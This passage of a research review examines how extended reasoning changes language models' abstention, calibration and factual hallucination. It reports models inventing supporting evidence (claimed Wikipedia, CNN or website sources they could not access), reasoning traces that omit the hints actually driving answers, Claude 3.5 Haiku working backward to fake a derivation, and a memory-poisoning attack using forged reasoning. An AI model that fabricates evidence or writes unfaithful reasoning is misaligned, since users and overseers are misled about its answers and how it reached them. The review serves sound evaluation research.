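The models' overall scores clearly improved with thinking. On questions about things plainly visible in the recording, Sonnet 4.6 rose from 74% to 90%. On questions about the limits of evidence, its best gain was under 6 points, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse at three of the four thinking levels than without thinking.

Liu and colleagues take the GPT-5.5 results as a sign that reasoning interferes with abstention. The evidence is thin, because the drop from no thinking to medium effort amounts to four questions. With so few questions, chance could produce a difference of around 10 points. A safer reading is that thinking helped these models find what was in the record but had no detectable effect on whether they noticed what was missing.

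In the study's main ranking of models on the recordings, reasoning models got 6% to 21% of the questions wrong, and the others got 26% to 57% wrong. This gap isn't a fair measure of what thinking does, because the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens and the others only 256.

Liu and colleagues ran similar tests in a simple game world, where a model might have to say what is in a sealed room that nobody has looked into. Both models got these questions wrong only about 1% of the time at every level of thinking, which left little room for thinking to help. On questions about the results of actions, such as which paths a flood would block, Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 20% without thinking to 27% at the maximum, while GPT-5.5's stayed near 25%. In chess, where a model can work out every answer from the position and the rules, thinking cut GPT-5.5's error rate from 48% to 0.3%.

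The second test, from *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,048 notes on patients at a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Psychiatrists judged that about 9% of the notes contained too little information for a diagnosis. The models received each note in up to five parts. After each part they could diagnose the patient or ask for more information, and at the end they could decline to diagnose.

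With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly diagnosed 24.2% of the patients whose notes were insufficient. The rate was 18.9% with a thinking budget of 128 tokens and 23.2% with 2,048. There were about 95 such patients, so these rates amount to 23, 18 and 22 people, and the differences could easily be chance.

Those rates are lower than most other models', but Gemini achieved them by declining to diagnose most patients, whether or not their notes were sufficient. At the largest budget it failed to diagnose 71% of the patients whose notes were sufficient, and Presacan and colleagues found similarly high rates at the other settings. More thinking made the diagnoses it gave more accurate but didn't help it tell sufficient notes from insufficient ones.

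Thinking lowered the same model's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 58% to 12%. On obscure facts, thinking produced candidate answers, which Gemini then gave. On the psychiatric notes, where the prompt told it to diagnose only on sufficient evidence, Gemini stayed cautious however long it thought.

### A protocol for testing one model

A reader who needs to know how thinking affects a particular model can test it in a few steps.

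1. Fix the exact version of the model and choose a prompt that allows it to decline. Try the prompt on about 100 questions first. If the model declines almost none or more than 80% of them, change the wording before the main test, and then use the same wording at every setting, including with thinking off.
2. Test with thinking off, if the model allows it, and at low, medium and high effort, and record the average length of the traces. Two settings aren't enough, because a model like GPT-5 mini can abstain more with a little thinking and less with a lot.
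3. Report right, wrong and declined answers as shares of all questions, with unfinished responses in a column of their own. With 800 questions per setting, a change of more than 5 points is unlikely to be chance. With 100, it takes a change of about 14 points when the model declines around half of the questions.
4. Run one setting twice. If 8% of the responses change between right, wrong and declined when nothing else has changed, a similar number of changes between low and high effort means little.
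5. Repeat the test with a prompt that doesn't mention declining. If thinking increases abstention only when the prompt asks for it, the result applies only to products that include the same instruction.

Developers can choose a setting by scoring each one with a penalty for wrong answers, based on how harmful a wrong answer would be. On SimpleQA, with a penalty of 1, turning thinking on lowers Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from −16.5 to −30.7 but raises GPT-5's from −4.4 to 26.5. On FRAMES, where thinking helps Gemini combine facts, its score rises from −8.2 to 16.3, so the better setting for Gemini depends on what its users ask.

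## Whether the model checks its draft and then declines

Thinking makes some models decline more questions and others fewer. OpenAI suggested that the models that decline more do so because extra thinking lets them notice gaps in their knowledge. Suppose a user asks who received a minor engineering award in 2010. The model drafts a name in its trace and looks for support, such as what the person worked on or who else was considered. It finds little, so it answers "I don't know."

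For this explanation to hold, the model's internal activity has to differ between facts it has stored and facts it lacks. The trace has to express this difference as doubt about the draft, and the model then has to act on the doubt by declining to answer. If any step fails, the model guesses. For example, if this difference is present on 80% of the questions a model can't answer, and the model expresses doubt on 75% of those and acts on the doubt half the time, self-checking makes it decline only 30% of the questions it can't answer.

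A model can also decline without checking a draft. Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer 75% of the SimpleQA questions without writing a reasoning trace. Counting abstentions therefore doesn't show whether a model checked a draft first. When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B thought longer, most of the errors it avoided became abstentions, but this could happen either because the model found its draft answers weak or because it became more cautious.

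### A signal of not knowing

The most detailed evidence of such a signal comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model. In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic split its internal activity into "features", patterns that each respond to a recognizable idea, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name, and traced which features pushed the model toward each word of its answer.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologized and replied that it couldn't find a sports figure with that name. This response came from a group of "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever a user asks something and which an unfamiliar name strengthens. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". Haiku therefore seems to decline unless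 it recognizes the name.

The researchers tested this by changing the features. When they activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening those features during the Jordan question sometimes made it sound unsure. But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline the Jordan question, and most changes had to be large to have an interesting effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

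The same circuit may explain one of Haiku's errors. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. So the signal partly reflects whether the model recognizes the subject of the question, even if it doesn't know the requested fact. For example, a large model may know the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award and several of its winners without knowing who won in 2010.

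Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know*. They distinguish false answers based on associations with the subject from false answers that have little connection to it. The second kind leaves a distinctive pattern in the model's internal activity, which makes it easy to detect. The first kind involves much the same recall process as correct answers and is hard to tell apart from them. The researchers conclude that a model's internal states reflect how it recalls information, not whether the result is true. If so, self-checking should work worst on plausible errors about familiar subjects.

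A model may be overconfident even if its internal signal of uncertainty is good, because it may express that signal poorly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence more accurately. Before training, the model expressed high confidence in most of its wrong answers. The training mainly affected a late stage of the model's processing, which the paper takes as a sign that the model already had the information and learned to express it more clearly.

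### Does reasoning make confidence more accurate?

If a trace brings out the signal, a model should be better at estimating how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers usually test this with calibration error and AUROC. To calculate calibration error, they group answers by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups. AUROC is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a model that can't tell them apart and 1 for a perfect one. AUROC matters more for abstention, because a model that is 90% confident in every answer would either answer every question or decline every question, whatever its threshold.

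Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts of the same size. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and told every model to solve the question, assess its confidence, and pick one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though their accuracy was almost the same. The chat model chose 85% or 95% confidence for over four fifths of its answers.

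As with earlier comparisons of these two models, the difference could come from chat training that only one of them had. Comparing Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off should be cleaner, but its published scores with thinking on are identical to those of QwQ, a different reasoning model, on all six question sets. One model's scores were probably copied to the other by mistake.

Better evidence comes from a test in which researchers prevented R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from writing a reasoning trace. On TriviaQA, this raised its calibration error from 0.042 to 0.150 and lowered its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.69. On NonambigQA, a harder set of factual questions, AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.62. Accuracy dropped by only about 3 points on each set. Thinking therefore made this model much better at recognizing its errors but only slightly more accurate.

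The researchers also interrupted traces at every tenth of their length. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the trace went on, while chat models that explained their answers step by step showed no consistent improvement. Giving chat models three examples of a reasoning model's trace to imitate helped them. With these examples, GLM-4-32B's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

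These results support the idea that a trace can bring out a signal, but not quite in the way the self-checking explanation suggests. Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their own confidence, even when prompted to, so the researchers inserted a sentence to start the assessment. Removing this self-assessment from the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B made little difference. Most of the benefit seems to have come from thinking about the question rather than from explicitly asking "do I know this?"

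Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found less favorable results in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, where they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to state their confidence in their answers to five sets of questions. The models were mostly overconfident, often stating confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. Claude was the best calibrated overall, and Gemini and o3-mini were the worst.

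Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they compared. Mei and colleagues tested no non-reasoning models, so their finding that reasoning models are overconfident doesn't show that reasoning caused the overconfidence. The reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested were also overconfident (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rarely stated a confidence below 55%), but less so than the chat models.

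Calibration error also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.15 if it gets 75% of the questions right, 0.40 if it gets half right, and 0.80 if it gets 10% right. In all three cases, its stated confidence does nothing to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Mei and colleagues included SimpleQA, where models get many questions wrong, while most models in the other study got over 70% of the TriviaQA questions right.

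The studies also differed in how they varied the amount of thinking. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared responses with and without a reasoning trace, while Mei and colleagues raised the effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini from low to high. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, higher effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, and the calibration error rose more.

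On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, calibration error rose with more thinking, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the model's average confidence. Both models therefore became more confident in their wrong answers.

Both studies are compatible with the idea that only the first stretch of thinking helps. When Yoon and colleagues lengthened traces by adding "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve further. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's abstentions similarly rose at low effort and fell again at high effort.

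Later work is also divided. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) links larger reasoning budgets to overconfidence. But it set those budgets through the prompt, for example by asking for two or three sentences of reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about models trained to write long traces. It also warns that a stated confidence may reflect how fluent the preceding reasoning was. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on tasks with several correct solutions. As these tasks became harder, models that wrote long reasoning lowered their confidence, while models that wrote short reasoning stayed overconfident. On such tasks, continuing to find new solutions may signal to a model that it hasn't found them all, but it has no equivalent clue when recalling a birthday.

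*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before thinking, which estimates whether it can solve the question, from its confidence afterward, which estimates whether a particular answer is right. Checking a draft can improve only the second estimate. This distinction may explain some of these conflicts. With thinking off, a model has only the first estimate, so it might decline a question that looks too hard, yet answer the same question with thinking on because it has found a plausible candidate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's behavior on SimpleQA would fit this explanation, though nobody has shown that it is the cause.

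### Asking for a second look

Mei and colleagues also tested checking as a separate step. After a model answered, they gave its trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly increased the average calibration error. Asking the copy to look for flaws reduced the error for R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers given 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

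The improvement doesn't prove that the copies found real flaws. Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right and assigns 90% confidence to each. If a request for criticism lowers every estimate to 70%, the calibration error falls from 0.60 to 0.40, even though the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Consistent with this, the most critical prompt slightly increased the average error on StrategyQA, an easier set. Showing that a second look helps a model decline the right questions would require either AUROC or the accuracy of the answers left after the model withdraws the doubtful ones.

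### When better self-knowledge means fewer abstentions

A model that becomes better at judging its answers may decline less often. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1-32B on 30 competition mathematics problems, with between 500 and 8,000 tokens of thinking. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its final answer. Software withheld any answer whose probability fell below a threshold, such as 95%, so the models never chose to abstain themselves.

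With more thinking, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved more problems and became more confident in its right answers, so more answers passed the 95% confidence threshold and it abstained less. The accuracy of the answers it gave sometimes fell, because it now answered problems on which it had previously abstained. When a wrong answer lost one point, both models still scored much better with the 95% threshold than when they answered everything.

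This shows why a lower abstention rate doesn't always mean worse self-knowledge, at least where a model can work out the answer. But the test contains only 30 problems.

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found a further weakness in confidence based on token probabilities. When filters use these probabilities to score a whole trace, much of what they detect is the trace's length. Short traces are more often correct, perhaps because easy problems need less work. Jurayj and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they forced all the traces at a given budget to the same length and used only the answer's probability.

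### Doubt in the trace and a definite answer

The right doubts in a trace help only if the final answer reflects them. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the AbstentionBench judge the traces as well as the final answers, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but the models still gave definite final answers. At first sight, the models had detected the problem but answered anyway.

But including the traces also lowered precision, because the judge found doubt on more of the questions that did have answers. The drop was largest for models such as s1, which write "Wait" and criticize their own work at length. Some of the doubt is therefore stylistic. A model that questions every step of a math problem it can solve should still answer it, so a doubtful trace followed by a definite answer isn't always an error.

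Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined whether models recognize unanswerable problems that they fail to decline. They tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the edited mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. The prompt forbade extra assumptions and told the models to answer "I don't know" if information was missing. The models failed either by inventing what they needed, such as a $9.99 handling charge that the problem didn't mention, or by repeating the same reasoning until they had used their 10,000 tokens, often after noting that the problem lacked information.

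The researchers interrupted these failed traces at several points and asked for an answer. The models could correctly reply "I don't know" in over half of the circular traces, and in a smaller but still notable share of the traces that led to an invented answer. When asked at the same points why the problem had no answer, the models often gave the right reason.

This is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems. Asking why a problem has no answer already reveals that it has none. If a single "I don't know" counts as recognition, a long trace also gives the model many chances to produce one. A model with a 10% chance of giving that reply at each of ten independent points would give it at least once in about 65% of traces. Liu and colleagues found that the model gave this reply at fewer of the stopping points, and with less confidence, in failed traces than in traces that ended in a correct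 abstention.

The second test used probes trained on the models' internal activity as they worked on 2,000 pairs of problems, with one answerable and one unanswerable version in each pair. The probes were then tested on classifying other problems as answerable or unanswerable. Guessing would be right half of the time, and the accuracy of most probes rose above 80% by the end of the trace. So the activity contains information about whether a problem can be solved. But the probes may partly be detecting doubts that the model has already written down, and their success doesn't show that the information affects the answer.

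Finally, the researchers used the probe to intervene. They ran it at the end of each segment of the trace. If it judged the problem likely to be unanswerable, they inserted an instruction warning that information might be missing and ordering the model to stop and say "I don't know" if its reasoning depended on an assumption. They also made the model end its reasoning early. The test set had 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems, all checked by hand. These are the percentages before and after the intervention for three of the models:

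| Model | Declined | Invented an answer | Never finished | Right on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17 → 61 | 28 → 16 | 55 → 23 | 62 → 61 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21 → 74 | 25 → 15 | 54 → 11 | 70 → 67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47 → 75 | 17 → 12 | 36 → 12 | 61 → 62 |

Abstention rose sharply with little loss of accuracy, but most of the new abstentions replaced unfinished traces, not invented answers. For Qwen3-8B, unfinished traces fell by 24 points and invented answers by 4. In all three models, answering anyway was a smaller problem than failing to finish. A test that forced an answer after a few thousand tokens would have hidden this.

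The instruction mattered more than the early stop. With the early stop alone, the models invented answers more often than they did with no intervention, and the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 17% to 30%.

Using the probe raised abstention in R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 61%, while waiting for the model to say "I don't know" at an interruption raised it to only 53%. This suggests that the internal signal contains something that the model's interim answers don't express. Inserting the same instruction at a random point would help show how much of the gain comes from the signal and how much from the forceful instruction. The results cover only mathematics problems with faulty wording, not questions about facts the model doesn't know.

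### Whether the trace shows what drove the answer

A model can write one thing in its trace and base its answer on another, so written doubt may not help produce the answer, even though the discussion so far has assumed it does. In April 2025 Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

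Training Claude to rely more on its reasoning by solving harder mathematics and coding problems made it mention hints more often at first. The rate then leveled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

These percentages don't carry over directly to abstention. The questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed the trace to answer them, and Anthropic notes that a harder task might force a model to write out its true reasoning. The percentages are also uncertain, because a later attempt to repeat the experiment found that R1 mentioned the hints far more often than Anthropic reported, and that the rate depended heavily on which model judged the traces.

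The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku includes an example closer to checking a draft. The researchers asked for a calculation that involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute on its own, and gave it the answer a user had supposedly found by hand. Haiku wrote out steps that led to that answer, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the answer to choose an intermediate number that would fit. A reasoning model could do the same with its own draft, writing details to support a name it has already chosen, and the trace would look like a successful check.

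Conversely, a model might decide to decline as soon as it reads an unfamiliar name, as Haiku does, and then write out a search that doesn't affect the outcome. Reading the trace can't rule this out. For many current closed models, outsiders can't read the full trace anyway, because the developers release only a summary.

### Editing the doubt

Researchers can test whether written doubt causes abstention by editing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Yoon and colleagues ran a similar test, but measured stated confidence instead of abstention. They had GPT-4.1 edit traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in two ways, then gave the edited traces back to the original model. One edit removed or reworded phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". The other cut every alternative and change of direction, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. The researchers read 100 examples of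 each edit and found that over 90% met their requirements.

| Trace | TriviaQA calibration error | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA calibration error | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Doubtful phrases removed | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

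Accuracy barely changed with either edit, so these differences reflect the model's confidence. Without the doubtful phrases, the model became overconfident but was even better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it almost always stated either 95% or 65% confidence, and the 95% answers were generally right while the 65% answers were generally wrong. Words like "maybe" therefore lowered its confidence, but it didn't need them to recognize errors. Removing the alternatives harmed its confidence estimates more, which fits the idea that considering a second candidate is part of the check.

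A model that declines whenever its confidence is below 50% would almost never decline after the first edit, even though its confidence ranks its answers well. With a threshold of 80%, it would decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The effect on abstention therefore depends on the model's threshold, which this experiment didn't measure.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited traces on mathematics, science and logic problems. They changed the traces of nine open models at five points, using seven kinds of edit, and let each model continue eight times. The models usually recovered from inserted errors and irrelevant text, and these disruptions prompted expressions such as "wait" and "let me check". Rewording the trace in a smoother style suppressed such expressions and lowered accuracy. Doubt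 seems to help these models correct mistakes. But every problem was one that all the models could solve, so "I don't know" was never the right response, and the rewording changed more than the doubt.

A direct test could start with 300 obscure questions that a model usually declines with thinking on but answers wrongly with thinking off. The experimenter would make two copies of each reasoning trace, removing the doubts and failed searches from one and an equal amount of neutral text from the other. The model would continue from the end of each copy ten times. Suppose it declines 90% of the time with the original traces, 85% with the neutral text removed and 40% with the doubts removed. About 45 percentage points of its abstention would then depend on the written doubts. If all three rates stayed near 90%, the doubts would reflect the decision to decline rather than cause it.

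An experimenter could test the last step, from doubt to declining, by adding doubt to traces that ended in an answer. If the model then declined to give its right answers as often as its wrong ones, it would be responding to any expression of doubt, whatever the cause. Doubt is useful only if it also arises more often when the draft is wrong. The experimenter can check this by comparing unedited traces from questions the model gets right with those from questions it gets wrong.

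A third test would leave the written reasoning unchanged and alter the internal signal, as Anthropic's researchers did with the Batkin question. If activating the known-answer features made a reasoning model give a name after a trace that expressed doubt throughout, the signal would be affecting the answer directly rather than through what the model had written. Only a developer or someone else with the model's weights can run this test.

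## Whether thinking itself produces the false answer

If written doubts can lead a model to decline, other things it writes may lead it to answer. When gpt-oss-20b thought longer, nearly all of its new errors on SimpleQA came from questions it had declined at low effort, but that doesn't show what happened in the traces. In a longer trace, a model can recall a fact it has stored, but it can also invent support for a guess. Sometimes the extra length just lets it reach an answer, right or wrong. A model that has thought about what the user wants may also change the facts to match.

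### Retrieving a stored fact

A question like "Who wrote this book?" requires no working out, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall* by turning thinking on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is [X] married to?"

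Researchers collected 100 answers to each question with and without thinking, and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of *k*. Thinking therefore gave the models access to facts that they almost never produced without it, even in 100 attempts. Questions marked as needing several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, though few questions were marked that way.

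To find out why, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Compared with thinking off, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Real traces gave about 28% and 57%, on slightly smaller sets of questions, so meaningless text provided most of the gain when the model answered once. Over many attempts, filler never did as well as real traces.

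A single "Let me think." helped less than the long version, so the benefit comes partly from length, probably because the model does some computation for every token before it answers. When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini answered 2019 with thinking off. With thinking on, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't make. Gemini also answered 2018 after filler of the same length, but not after one short sentence. On SimpleQA Verified, the gains from filler shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens.

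The content of a trace also helps. The researchers extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to Gemini with thinking off. These facts helped more than filler of the same length. For example, without thinking, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal. Given the first nine kings from its own trace, it named the tenth correctly, but with filler it named the seventh.

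These experiments changed the reasoning trace but kept the model fixed, so they are good evidence that thinking can improve recall. Better recall also explains why a fall in abstention can be an improvement. With thinking on, GPT-5 declined fewer SimpleQA questions and got twice as many right.

But Gekhman and colleagues measured right answers, not abstention, and pass@k doesn't count the wrong answers among the k attempts. A model with a 3% chance of being right on each attempt has a 95% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts, but a user who asks once will get the right answer only 3% of the time.

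Thinking can also lead a model to answer incorrectly when it would have been right without thinking. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3-8B's answers to the same TriviaQA questions with and without thinking. Thinking corrected a wrong answer on 11.7% of the questions and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 7.5%, which is about one in seven of the questions the model got right without thinking. Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. When thinking made the answer wrong, the reasoning often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

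Some of these changes may be less harmful than they look. Wang and colleagues counted every response that wasn't right as wrong, so replacing a right answer with "I don't know" would count as a change from right to wrong. Some answers would also change if the model ran twice in the same mode.

### When the recalled facts are invented

A model that prompts itself with related facts may get those facts wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact in the 100 traces for each question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the rates were 71.1% and 32.2%.

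Hard questions could produce both false facts and false answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. They plotted the success rate of traces with false facts against that of clean traces and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference, and the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. However, a question needed only 10 traces of each kind to be included, so the success rates vary by chance, and this variation in the clean traces' rates lowers the slope even if false facts do no harm. The comparison within questions is therefore much weaker evidence than the overall gap suggests.

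The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* raises another problem. The researchers observed false facts but didn't insert them, and a model that knows little about a subject may invent both a supporting detail and an answer without one causing the other. The survey proposes planting true, unsupported and false premises in otherwise similar traces and measuring which ones the model reuses. The most direct evidence it found of such reuse is an attack in which forged reasoning, stored in a model's memory, affected the model's later work. The attack shows that reuse is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary questions.

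False facts in a reasoning trace can be a useful warning of a wrong answer, even if they don't cause it. Choosing only traces whose facts were all correct would have raised Gemini's accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. To do this, a developer would need several traces for each question and a way to check their facts.

### From a guess to a confident answer

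Zhao and colleagues published two traces from gpt-oss-20b on the question of when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, a scientific society for AI. The prompt included an instruction to answer only if sure. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, leaned toward 2012, and ended with "I'm uncertain. I'll say I don't know."

At high effort, the model tried 2008 and 2004 before turning to 2005. To support that year, it wrote that it recalled a sentence announcing the award, that Mylopoulos's CV might list it, and finally that the society's website named him among the 2005 fellows. The model had no web access, and this evidence was false. It wrote several times that it needed to be sure, and by the end it was "fairly sure it's 2005". The correct year is 1993, but the trace also stated falsely that the society had named its first fellows in 2001, which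 would rule out 1993.

A second pair of traces follows the same pattern. The question was about a video game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands*, and the model got the release year of *Wonderlands* wrong at both low and high effort. It declined to answer at low effort, but at high effort it wrote out a plot summary, introduced it with "From Wikipedia", and used it to choose a villain.

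These case studies were chosen to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how often it occurs. Each trace is also a single random sample. If the researchers had run the low-effort setting again, the model might have answered 2012.

In a broader measurement, Zhao and colleagues found that in gpt-oss-20b's wrong responses on SimpleQA, the false answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. They take this as a sign of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the false answer probably appeared later in absolute terms. For example, 45.7% of the way through a 100-token trace is around token 46, while 17.2% of the way through an 800-token trace is around token 138. At high effort, the model wrote much more after it had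 a candidate, which gave it more opportunity to invent support but doesn't show that the support changed its answer.

Repeating a candidate answer may raise a model's confidence in it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images. When the models were wrong, their final confidence in the answer was higher if the reasoning trace had mentioned it more often. In a small experiment, a model had to reason and answer again with its earlier reasoning and answers still in its context. After one such round, it assigned its answer a probability close to 100%. A high probability may reflect copying more than a stronger belief, since language models easily copy text that is already in their context.

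Such traces also express doubt. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, counted hedging words, such as "perhaps", in traces about internet standards, a subject where every claim can be checked against published documents. Traces that ended in a false answer averaged 37 hedging words, compared with 17 in traces that ended in a right one. The traces with false answers were also about 37% longer, which explains only part of the difference. The two groups of traces came from different questions, so difficulty may explain some of the rest. Doubt was more common when the answer was false, as the self-checking explanation requires, but the models answered anyway.

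### Thinking that ran out of tokens

A model may also decline because it runs out of tokens before finding a candidate answer, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when asked what bond Jeffrey Epstein posted at a Florida jail in July 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, the summary of the model's thinking ends with a plan to look for the amount, and the model declined to answer. With 512 tokens, the summary describes "getting confirmation" from CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents, none of which the model could access. It answered $2 million, but the bond was $3,000. The larger budget allowed the model to finish thinking and also to invent evidence.

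A low error rate at a small budget can therefore be a side effect of cutting the model off. On FRAMES, the set of questions that combine several facts, Flash got 26% wrong and 33% right with 256 tokens, compared with 35% wrong and 51% right with 2,048, so the cutoff prevented twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed when its thinking stopped early. One question asked who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. Pro worked out the new birth year, 1958, then ran out of tokens and answered "Harold Macmillan". With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have been ten in 1968 and correctly named Harold Wilson. At the 256-token budget, Pro declined 26% of FRAMES questions and Flash declined 41%. When Pro's budget doubled, 71.5% of the errors it avoided became right answers, so the same cutoff can hide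 errors in one model and cause them in another.

Both of Flash's summaries describe a search that the model couldn't carry out. Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when a model can search. They gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions that require finding obscure documents, with and without a search tool. With the tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. In this test, longer thinking did harm only when the model couldn't find new evidence and had to rely on what it had stored.

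### Pressure to satisfy the request

A model can satisfy some requests only by changing the facts. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. Niimi chose topics in which most important papers appear at conferences, so that the models would know many papers that weren't journal articles. The models had to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers, and could not add any explanation, so they had no permitted way to say that they couldn't find ten.

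Niimi compared GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and at medium effort, and Gemini at its minimal and high thinking levels. Gemini may still think a little at the minimal level. Twenty students looked up the resulting papers. The table gives percentages of the 250 records from each setting, and the fourth row is the remainder after the first three.

| Result | GPT-5.2, off → medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal → high |
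|---|---|---|
| Conference paper or preprint, presented as such | 74.8 → 13.2 | 66.0 → 26.0 |
| Real paper falsely presented as a journal article | 4.8 → 10.8 | 6.8 → 12.8 |
| Invented paper | 8.0 → 10.8 | 6.0 → 12.0 |
| Real journal article | 12.4 → 65.2 | 21.2 → 49.2 |
| Fully accurate details, whether or not it qualified | 56.0 → 66.4 | 63.2 → 49.2 |

With reasoning, one model cited Autoformer, a NeurIPS paper on forecasting, as an article in an IEEE journal, with a false volume and page range. The two models also invented 57 papers entirely when they used reasoning. Of these, 25 were surveys, perhaps because "a review of" sounds plausible in a title on almost any subject.

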